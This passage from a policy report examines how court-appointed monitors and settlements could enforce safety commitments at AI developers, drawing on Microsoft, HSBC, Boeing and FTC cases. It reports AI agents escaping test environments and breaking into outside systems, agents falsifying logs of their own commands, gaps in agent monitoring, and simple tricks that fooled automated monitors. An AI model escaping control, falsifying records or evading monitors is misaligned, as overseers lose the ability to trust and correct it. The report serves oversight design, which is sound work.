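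HSBC's case is a better test of what a monitor can find. In 2012 the bank admitted that it had failed to stop drug traffickers from laundering money, agreed to pay $1.9 billion, and accepted a monitor for five years. The monitor was Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor. According to a summary that the Justice Department filed in 2015, he found that HSBC was improving too slowly and that some managers had resisted criticism from the bank's own auditors. In December 2017 prosecutors accepted that the bank had met its obligations and dropped the charges. Leaked bank filings published in 2020 showed that HSBC had moved money for an international pyramid scheme while Cherkasky was monitoring it.

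The public could not judge that decision, because Cherkasky's full reports stayed secret. A federal judge had ordered the release of a redacted report after a customer asked for it, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2017. Prosecutors and the bank had argued that employees would speak less freely if their words might become public, and that criminals could learn where the bank's defenses were weak. An AI developer would make similar arguments about a report on its security, and they would often justify withholding the details.

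There is little systematic evidence on whether these monitors reduce misconduct. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its agreements with companies worked. Simply comparing companies with and without monitors would have the same selection problem as the merger studies, because prosecutors tend to require monitors at companies with the weakest compliance programs.

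### Police departments with and without monitors

The most direct evidence on adding a monitor comes from policing. The Justice Department investigates police departments it suspects of routine misconduct, such as excessive force. Some investigations end in a consent decree that changes how the police department recruits, trains and disciplines officers. The court often, but not always, appoints a team to monitor compliance. Goh (2020), in *Going Local*, asked whether these interventions reduce killings by police.

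Official statistics miss about half of those deaths, so Goh used Fatal Encounters, an independent database that draws on news reports, public records and volunteer contributions. She followed more than 900 police departments from 2000 to 2016. Of these, 36 had experienced some form of federal intervention.

Deaths fell by 29% in police departments with a consent decree and a court-appointed monitor, but did not change significantly in those with a consent decree and no monitor. Deaths also fell by 27% after the Justice Department opened an investigation, while they rose by 85% in departments that received only a letter of nonbinding recommendations.

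The difference between monitored and unmonitored decrees is encouraging but doesn't prove that monitors caused the drop in deaths. Monitors weren't assigned at random, and the departments that got one may have differed from the others in size, leadership or public pressure. Investigations usually follow a notorious incident, so deaths might have been unusually high beforehand and fallen without any intervention. With only 36 departments spread across several kinds of intervention, unmonitored decrees may also have shown no significant change because there were too few of them to detect one.

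The 85% rise is another reason for caution. Goh suggests that departments may have seen the letters as a minor penalty and carried on as before. That would explain why deaths did not fall, but not why they nearly doubled, so something else about those departments, or the years they received letters, probably contributed.

In a broader and more favorable review, Walker, who studies policing at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, credits the federal program with creating more accountability than any previous police reform. Together, the evidence suggests a monitor is worth having, though a negotiator should not expect a 29% improvement from appointing one at an AI developer.

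### What separated good monitoring from bad

The company paid in all the corporate cases, so payment alone can't explain why some monitors found more than others. They differed more in their powers and their readers:

| | Microsoft's committee | Facebook's assessor under the 2012 order | Facebook's assessor under the 2019 settlement | HSBC's monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose | Each side chose one member, and those two chose the third | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, but the FTC could approve or remove | Prosecutors had to approve |
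| Basis for findings | Source code, interviews and its own tests | Controls that management described | Its own fact-gathering and tests | Interviews, records and its own tests |
| Main readers | The government, which updated a judge | The FTC, after the first report only on request | The FTC and a board committee | Prosecutors, bank regulators and the bank |
| Published | Regular summaries in court filings | Redacted versions | No duty to publish | A summary |

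A monitor has less reason to please the company if the company can't dismiss it, cut its budget or offer it more work. Microsoft's committee had all three protections. An accounting firm that hopes to sell other services to the same client still has a reason to please it, even if an agency approved the firm's appointment. The authority should therefore control the monitor's removal and budget, and the settlement should bar the monitor from working for the company or its competitors for some years afterward.

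The EU's General Court ruled that the European Commission acted unlawfully when it gave a trustee investigative powers over Microsoft and made the company pay the trustee's costs. The Commission has not appointed a trustee in a prohibition case since, according to Wolters Kluwer. It still uses trustees in commitment cases, where the company agrees to the arrangement, so a negotiated settlement can secure a monitor when an imposed decision might not.

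**Access and method.** Microsoft's committee learned the most by trying to use the documentation for its intended purpose, whereas PwC tested Facebook's controls against management's own account of them. A monitor needs the right to choose what to test, to see the underlying records and to speak to employees without a manager's permission. It also needs staff who can understand what they see, since a committee of lawyers would have learned little from access to source code.

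Someone with the power to act on the reports must also read them. Judge Kollar-Kotelly held regular hearings on Microsoft's progress, and both sides had to explain missed deadlines to her in person. Facebook did not have to send its later assessments to the FTC unless the agency requested them. A settlement should require that each report go directly to the enforcing authority and that the company answer every serious finding by a fixed date.

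Keeping a monitor's reports secret can protect candor and security, but it also hides failures. The Microsoft case offers a sensible compromise. The committee's reports were confidential, but the government and Microsoft filed public status reports, each writing its own part. Anyone could read how many problems remained, how serious they were and whether Microsoft had met its deadlines. An AI developer could publish the same kind of information about failed safeguards without explaining how to defeat them.

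The approach still has support. The judge in the Google search case ordered a technical committee in 2025, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) considers how to set it up. Both sides have appealed the court's rulings, so the committee may not have a record to judge for some time.

### What companies say about cost and scope

Companies often complain that monitors charge too much and keep expanding their work. When the Government Accountability Office interviewed 13 companies with monitors in 2009, more than half raised concerns about cost, scope or the amount of work the monitor had completed. The complaint is worth addressing because some monitors face no competition once they start and earn more by finding more work.

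In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, and appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to review the company's antitrust training and compliance. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour and billed about $138,000 for his first two weeks. Apple objected forcefully, saying that he was demanding interviews with senior executives and directors who had nothing to do with his task.

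An appeals court let Bromwich continue but confirmed that he could only assess Apple's compliance program, not look for new violations. The Justice Department recommended ending his work after two years, saying that Apple's program had improved even though the company had never fully cooperated. At the rate of that first bill, he would have cost about $3.6 million a year, or roughly 0.002% of Apple's revenue. For a company that size, the fee matters much less than the time and access a monitor demands.

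Page (2009) argued in *Section 2 Symposium* that the government was holding Microsoft to a standard of perfection with no real time limit, because dozens of engineers searching more than 25,000 pages of documentation would always find problems. Microsoft said it knew of no licensee that had been unable to use the protocols because of flaws in the documentation, and the government did not contradict it. Page thought Microsoft should have been held to what a competitive software company would do: meet its customers' practical needs, set a release date and fix the remaining faults later. The trustee in the European case applied a similar test, accepting the documentation once a developer could base a software project on it.

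Kollar-Kotelly had already answered part of this criticism. She said that much of the delay came from Microsoft assigning too few people at the start, and that an easier standard would have rewarded the understaffing. She also thought better documentation might attract licensees who had stayed away, although few came.

Page was still right that the job needed a clear end. The government came to share this view in 2009, when it agreed to a wind-down period and accepted that the next version of Windows would not justify another extension. The parties later set a date after which the committee would submit no new problems, and they set numerical targets for closing the old ones.

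His market test would work less well for AI safety. A licensee that found an error in Microsoft's documentation could call technical support, but people harmed by an escaped agent are often not the developer's customers and may not know which safeguard failed. An AI settlement could instead rank faults by severity, require the developer to fix all the serious ones, and tolerate a stated number of minor ones.

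In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division responded to the complaints about fees with a policy that caps monitors' hourly rates, requires a budget that prosecutors approve, and provides for meetings between prosecutors, the company and the monitor at least twice a year. A budget protects the company from an open-ended bill, but a tight one could stop a monitor from following up an unexpected finding. A reserve that the authority can release for a specific new problem would fund that work.

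## What a monitor would need to see inside an AI developer

Most outside testing of AI models would give a monitor little evidence of whether a developer was keeping its safety commitments. Testers usually get a nearly finished model through an online connection, shortly before its release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

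Such tests can measure a model's abilities, but they reveal little about how the developer uses and supervises it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI then suspended access to the model.

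### The evidence for each practice

Developers' own safety frameworks list measures that a settlement could cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, and 11 cover the security of model weights. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit to tests that bring out a model's full abilities. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a monitor could begin by checking compliance with that framework.

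| Practice | Evidence of compliance | Who holds it | How current it must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Full transcripts, the tools and number of attempts, and a record of the exact version tested | The developer's testing team and any outside testers | Before each release, and before staff start using the model |
| Training and release decisions | Minutes, risk assessments, staff objections, samples of training tasks | Executives, research leads and the board | Before the decision takes effect |
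| Monitoring of internal agents | Complete logs, the share of activity monitored, and what reviewers did about each alert | The engineers who run the monitoring | Continuous |
| Incident reporting | Alerts, outside complaints and the raw logs behind them | The developer, any victim, and sometimes a cloud company | Within hours or days |
| Security controls | Network settings, agents' permissions, records of access to model weights, and results of attempted break-ins | Security engineers and cloud companies | Continuous, with a check before each risky test |

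A good test result offers little assurance if the developer then releases a different version of the model. A monitor can check that the released model is the one that was tested by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a model's files that change if anything in the files changes. The monitor should also see versions saved during training, because troubling behavior can appear partway through and leave no visible trace in the final model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study so far of what outsiders would need to examine, makes this point.

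Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to interview employees and attend meetings, because minutes record what a committee decided but staff know how the process really works. Interviews and meetings would still miss some problems in training. For example, Anthropic found that a technical error had made its training rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. A monitor could find an error like that only by examining how the developer scores the model during training.

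Logs of internal agents would have the same problem as a 99% review requirement, because the small share left out can include important activity. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of agents' activity, but that monitoring did not run on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor would need to know which activity was missed and whether anyone reads the alerts in time. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its own system.

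An incident register lists only what the developer noticed. Some of Anthropic's incidents initially went undetected, so a monitor should search the raw logs for events that never reached the register. The logs may also be incomplete or falsified. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI incident on site and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Agents had also falsified the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. Records that agents can't alter, such as a victim's server logs, would help expose both problems.

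The volume of records is also a problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents used. At ten seconds an entry, one person would need about 3,300 hours to read the board alone, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. A monitor's budget would have to allow for similar costs.

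Security controls are the least explored area. As of September 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested them. In such an assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. A monitor could instruct a capable model to try to escape from a test environment and see whether anyone noticed. The settings change often, so passing a test in January is weak evidence that the controls still work in March. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but annual audits would be too infrequent for this purpose.

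### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of mid-July. The report deals partly with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

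METR published a review of that argument in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but changed no conclusions.

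METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But METR reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in a safeguard that any serious settlement would cover.

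The review shows that an outsider can find weak points in a developer's argument just by reading the full version. It could not establish whether the safeguards worked, because METR did not test them for the review. The reassurance also applies only to the current model, because it rests mainly on that model being weak, and its successor may not be. A five-year settlement would therefore need evidence about the safeguards themselves.

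Anthropic gave METR much more information, including extensive private data, for a second assessment, which covered how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The second assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk from the July models was low but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

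The deeper access came with more secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competing developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An attorney general who received only the public version could not judge which interpretation was right, so a settlement should entitle the attorney general to the full findings.

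### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has since invited outsiders in on a larger scale. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on November 16, 2026, names four organizations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the measures meant to control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehavior that the company's tests may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI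 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reasonably compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

OpenAI says that assessors will get access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes narrower terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read selected tests and a large number of past transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

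If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings.

Transluce controls the content of its public report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask for the removal of non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, so it could not have published its findings about the experimental models behind the July attack unless OpenAI had released them. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that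 OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

These terms are better than those METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for the whole post. They still fall short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend, which is continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and only a narrow right to redact.

**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's protocols call for assessors to disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a news report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

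The program is voluntary, and its critics say OpenAI has already retreated from a stronger promise. In September, Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, but he credits OpenAI for choosing credible assessors without being forced to. By December 4, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

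### What a court could compel

When OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can complain to a committee and tell the public. A monitor under a consent decree could have the authority to ask a judge to order the company to comply, and the judge could punish further refusal as contempt. Microsoft's Technical Committee had a right to access, and Microsoft could not withdraw from the arrangement as a developer can from a voluntary program.

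A decree could also require the developer to tell the monitor about every new internal model within a day. Neither METR's October review nor Transluce's pilot gave outsiders that right, and without it a monitor may not know that a model exists. The decree would have to state this requirement explicitly, because a court enforces the terms the parties agreed to, and those can be narrow, as Apple's monitor learned in the e-books case. Cloud companies would not usually be parties to the decree, so the authority might need a separate subpoena for their records. Advice from the developer's lawyers would normally stay confidential.

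Legal force could make the developer's staff more guarded. Charnock and colleagues point to Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that several states are already suing would worry that a monitor's notes would become evidence against it. An AI settlement could copy the Microsoft decree's ban on using a monitor's findings in court, with an exception for serious incidents that the developer concealed.

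Voluntary programs can still improve a later decree. A monitor can demand only the records it knows to ask for, and the current pilots should show which ones matter. Charnock and colleagues describe a 2026 pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and found that some agents' activity went entirely unmonitored because of flaws in how the software classified it. METR considered one of these flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems, so a lawyer drafting a decree would probably not have thought to ask about it.

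### Finding people who are both qualified and independent

Few people can do this work, and many of them know the people they would be inspecting. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

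The point about authority is correct for any voluntary arrangement, but the point about independence is harder to assess. METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic would not have wanted, including that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, so personal ties have not kept METR quiet. Nobody outside can know whether METR would have been harsher without those ties.

Banning everyone with past industry ties from monitoring would leave almost nobody to hire, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Regulators in other industries limit conflicts of interest instead. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and nuclear inspectors rotate between plants. A settlement could put someone with no ties to the industry in charge of the monitoring team, so that the authority has at least one independent person to rely on,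 and let that person hire specialists who disclose their ties.

There may not be enough specialists even on those terms. If five developers each needed a team the size of Apollo's, that would require 30 people full time, and more if each person had to wait a year between postings. The same few organizations also test new models before release and investigate incidents. An authority should therefore name its monitor early, because the best candidates may otherwise already be working for the company as voluntary assessors.

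### Secrecy and unsettled science

Outsiders could leak model weights or research methods, and developers will object to monitoring for this reason. A monitor needs to know who can access the weights and whether an unauthorized person or agent has tried to, but it rarely needs a copy of them. Monitors can work in the developer's offices on the developer's computers, as lawyers do when they inspect source code in patent cases without taking copies away. Charnock and colleagues think this is safer than remote access, since attackers can steal login details.

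For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competing developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR, an outside group, non-public information about their internal use of AI. They also let METR publish without their approval, according to Charnock and colleagues, although the public version omitted some supporting details.

The harder problem is that nobody can yet say how much safety work is enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies seldom make standardized claims that an auditor could check. Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks.

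Under a settlement, the monitor should therefore check only whether the developer did what it promised, not whether its models are safe. Before each test, the developer would state in writing which result would lead it to delay or restrict the model, and the monitor would check that it did so if that result occurred. The authority could still think the threshold too lenient, but the developer could no longer change it after seeing the result.

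### Why monitoring is still feasible

A competent inspector could look today for the kinds of errors behind most of the known breaches, without first answering unsolved questions about how models think. Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems because someone had left test machines connected to the internet. A misconfigured test environment let one of Meta's models do the same. OpenAI missed its agents' escape because of the gap in its monitoring.

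Incident reports may make monitoring look easier than it is, because people notice crude failures first. A model that quietly did poor work on safety research might never appear in one. METR also found that simple tricks reliably fooled Anthropic's automated monitors.

Preventing the ordinary failures would still help a good deal, because they have already caused real break-ins. Before each hacking test, someone outside the testing team could try to reach the internet from the test machine and record the result. This check would probably have exposed the open connections at Anthropic and Meta. It would have found nothing at OpenAI, where the agents used a flaw nobody knew about. But a list of tests running without monitoring would have shown why OpenAI was slow to notice the attack.

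## Enforcing the terms after a breach and keeping them in force

A monitor can report a breach, but only the authority or a court can punish it. The process for imposing a sanction depends on the legal form of the settlement and can take months to years.

### From breach to penalty

When the FTC suspects a breach, its staff investigate and the commissioners vote on whether to refer the case to the Justice Department. If they refer it, the department files a complaint in federal court. If the company has agreed to settle, the department files the proposed settlement at the same time, and the penalty takes effect once a judge approves the settlement. Without a settlement, the government has to litigate.

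Google went through this process within about 13 months of settling its first FTC privacy case. In October 2011 it settled charges about Buzz, its social network, and promised not to mislead people about their control over their data. The FTC (2012) then charged that for several months in 2011 and 2012, Google had placed advertising cookies on the computers of people using Apple's Safari browser, after telling them that Safari's default settings would block such tracking. Inside Privacy recounts that a Wall Street Journal article drew attention to the practice in February 2012. The Justice Department filed the case that August, and Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, then a record for breaching an FTC order. A judge approved the deal on November 16, nine months after the article.

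The FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, said companies that break such orders pay "many times what it would have cost to comply". Outsiders can't check whether Google did, because nobody published what it earned from the cookies. 9to5Mac calculated that the penalty equaled roughly five hours of Google's revenue, but even that could have exceeded the profit from one cookie in one browser.

Twitter's case took much longer. The company had been under an FTC order since March 2011, after hackers got into its systems. According to the Justice Department's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty*, from May 2013 to September 2019 Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, without disclosing that it also used them to target advertising. The practice affected more than 140 million people. Twitter settled in May 2022, nine years after the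 alleged breach began, for $150 million, or about $1 per affected user.

The FTC can't fine a first violation of this kind, as Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) notes, so without the 2011 order Twitter would probably have paid the agency nothing. The new settlement also required a written privacy review before each new product that collects private information.

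Even Google's nine months would be too slow for a dispute about whether a developer may release a model next week. A settlement could set up a faster procedure, for example by requiring the developer to give the authority 14 days' notice of a release. If the authority objected, an expert both sides had chosen in advance would rule within ten days. The developer would hold the model back until the ruling, which would give it a reason to hand over evidence quickly. The developer could lose a lot of sales over a mistaken objection, so it could fairly ask that each objection identify a specific test the developer had missed or failed.

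### Boeing's broken agreement

Boeing's case shows that prosecutors can declare a breach and still decline to go to trial. In January 2021 the company admitted that employees had misled regulators about flight-control software on its 737 Max aircraft, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion and improve its compliance program. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, and they agreed to drop the criminal charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

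On January 5, 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight. That May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement. The Justice Department later said Boeing had failed to "sufficiently design, implement, and enforce" a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. A monitor would have checked that program from the start. It is less certain that a monitor would have forced Boeing to fix it, since HSBC's managers resisted criticism even with a monitor in place.

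Boeing agreed in 2024 to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December as contrary to the public interest. The Justice Department, by then under a new administration, decided to drop the case under a new deal in which Boeing would pay fines, compensate victims' families and hire a compliance consultant in place of the monitor. The new deal was worth $1.1 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025).

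O'Connor approved the dismissal on November 6, 2025, 18 months after prosecutors declared the breach, because he thought the law gave him no choice. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". TribLive reports that he also questioned why the government would trust Boeing to reform itself without a monitor after it had failed to do so under the first agreement. Some families went to a federal appeals court. The Justice Department says the court rejected their challenges, partly because it had no power to review the substance of the decision to dismiss.

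Prosecutors had a strong position because Boeing had already admitted the facts behind the charge, but they chose to give up most of that advantage. Other breaches have ended differently. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, broke a 2019 settlement over bribery by withholding documents from prosecutors. In 2023 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay another $206 million. A negotiator can't count on either outcome, so a settlement with an AI developer should include some consequences that apply without a new decision by prosecutors, such as a longer settlement term or the appointment of a monitor.

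### How often companies reoffend

The best-known figure on repeat offending comes from Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, who said in October 2021 that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. The share of companies that reoffend is a different figure, which depends on how many companies had settled before. Suppose 15 of 100 new settlements are with companies that had settled earlier. If 100 companies had earlier settlements, 15% of them settled again, but if 300 did, only 5% settled again.

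The figure has other problems. Some companies' earlier cases concerned unrelated conduct in another country or subsidiary. Large companies also have more employees who might break the law, and prosecutors may examine these companies more closely after a first case. On the other hand, the figure leaves out breaches that prosecutors never discover.

The record of three technology companies is more worrying. In 2011 and 2012 the FTC put Twitter, Google and Facebook under 20-year privacy orders, and all three later paid penalties for alleged breaches, including Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019. Three companies are too few to establish a breach rate, and each had many products that might break an order. A leading AI developer would be in much the same position, with many products and terms that last for years, so its settlement should specify what happens after a first breach and what changes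 after a second.

### When a breach pays

A penalty deters a breach only if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is greater than what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose OpenAI had promised to finish certain tests before releasing a model, and finishing them would delay the release by four weeks. The company was taking in about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That is $3.8 billion every four weeks. Most of that would keep coming in from existing models during a delay, but if the new model would raise sales by 10%, skipping the tests would earn the company about $380 million.

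The gain could be larger. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose nearly 50% in one quarter as demand grew for newer models and business products. If newer models caused the entire increase, four weeks of the added revenue would be worth about $1 billion. Both estimates may be too high because they count revenue rather than profit, but they also leave out customers who would switch to a competitor permanently.

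California's ordinary penalties are far too small to constrain a frontier AI developer. The state's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California is seeking that amount from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of the 80 escapes alleged in the complaint counted as one violation, the two defendants would pay $400,000 in total.

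Breaking a court order costs slightly more. Under *Section 17207* of the California Business and Professions Code (2023), a company that intentionally violates an unfair-competition injunction owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Releasing a model 28 days early would cost two defendants up to $336,000 combined, about as much as OpenAI takes in every four minutes.

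The total depends heavily on how a judge counts violations. If each person who used the untested model counted as a violation, about 63,000 users would be enough to match the $380 million gain, and ChatGPT has far more users than that in California. The state's courts have allowed large counts in deceptive marketing cases. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, with each misleading communication counted as a violation. A judge might not treat a skipped safety test the same way, so the settlement should define a violation or set its own penalty. A penalty of $5 million, as in Live Nation's latest deal, would be much too small to offset the $380 million gain.

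A fine at the EU AI Act's limit of 3% of turnover would be about $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. It would outweigh a $380 million gain if the developer saw more than a 25% chance of paying it. But the Act bases the limit on turnover in the previous financial year. If turnover had doubled since then, the maximum fine would be half as large, and the required chance would rise to 51%. Delay would also weaken the deterrent. At a 10% annual discount rate, $1.5 billion due in four years is worth about $1 billion today, which raises the required chance from 25% to 37%.

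Authorities also rarely impose the maximum fine. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking its browser commitment, which was about 1% of the company's turnover and a tenth of the antitrust limit. If OpenAI were fined a tenth of the AI Act's limit, it would pay $150 million, and it would gain more than that from the breach even if the fine were certain.

A court order that takes the model off the market works differently because the developer loses more when the model earns more. If releasing four weeks early leads to a 12-week suspension, the developer loses three times what it gained, however much the model earns. The threat of suspension deters early release if the chance of being suspended is greater than one in three.

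| Sanction | Size | Chance needed if the gain is $380 million | Chance needed if the gain is $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California penalty, counted by the day | $336,000 | Too small even if certain | Too small even if certain |
| EU fine at the 3% limit | $1.5 billion | 25% | 67% |
| EU fine at a tenth of the limit | $150 million | Too small even if certain | Too small even if certain |
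| 12-week suspension of the model | Three times the gain | 33% | 33% |

The calculation assumes that the developer cares only about money. Developers also have to consider their reputation, their staff and the damage an accident could do, so many would finish the tests anyway. The settlement matters most for developers that would otherwise leave the tests unfinished.

Judges would hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and businesses already rely on, and no order can recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights. It is better to bar the developer from releasing a model until the monitor certifies that the tests are complete. Anyone could then see whether the developer had released a model without a certificate, so detection would be nearly certain, and a judge could act before customers came to depend on the model.

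### Fixed terms and requests to change them

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A typical five-year EU commitment made that month would still bind a developer in late 2026, under terms written before companies ran hundreds of AI agents. A 20-year FTC order would last until 2042, but a three-year deferred prosecution agreement would have expired in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face.

Long orders have critics too. *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (Villafranco, 2026) describes a comment in which the law firm Kelley Drye points out that the FTC's agency orders last 20 years by default, that its court orders last forever, and that nobody has seriously reconsidered this in decades. The criticism is stronger for technical details than for basic duties. A particular hacking test may be useless in two years, but requiring outsiders to test for hacking ability will probably still make sense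 in ten. A settlement can keep the basic duty in force for a long time and schedule reviews of the details, with an extra review whenever a newly trained model crosses one of the developer's own capability thresholds.

A settlement can also renew automatically. Microsoft's decree ran three and a half years over because the company had not finished its documentation, but each extension took negotiation or a ruling. The parties could instead agree that the term extends by a year at a time until the monitor certifies two years without a serious breach. The company would then have to prove that it was ready for release, rather than just wait for a fixed term to end. The monitor would need protection from pressure to certify early. Giving the authority time after the expiry date to investigate earlier conduct would also help. Boeing's agreement gave prosecutors six extra months to decide whether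 the company had complied, and they declared the breach during that period.

Companies sometimes try to get out of an order before its term ends. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, five months after it settled with the FTC, and later renamed it X. Musk cut staff who worked on compliance, and the outside assessor reported steady delays because executives kept leaving, according to Engadget's *Judge rejects X's attempt nullify its FTC privacy settlement*. X asked a federal court to change or end the order, complaining that the FTC's investigation was biased and out of control. In November 2023 the judge essentially ruled that he had no authority to change or end an FTC order, as MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Scrap X Corp. Deal With FTC Over Ad-Targeting Snafu* reports.

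X then petitioned the FTC to cancel the order or end it in December 2026. The FTC (2026) asked for public comments on the petition in June 2026. X argues that Twitter no longer exists, that everyone responsible for the violations has left, and that the order costs millions of dollars without protecting anyone. Its lawyers also cite the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration told the FTC to reconsider orders that burden AI.

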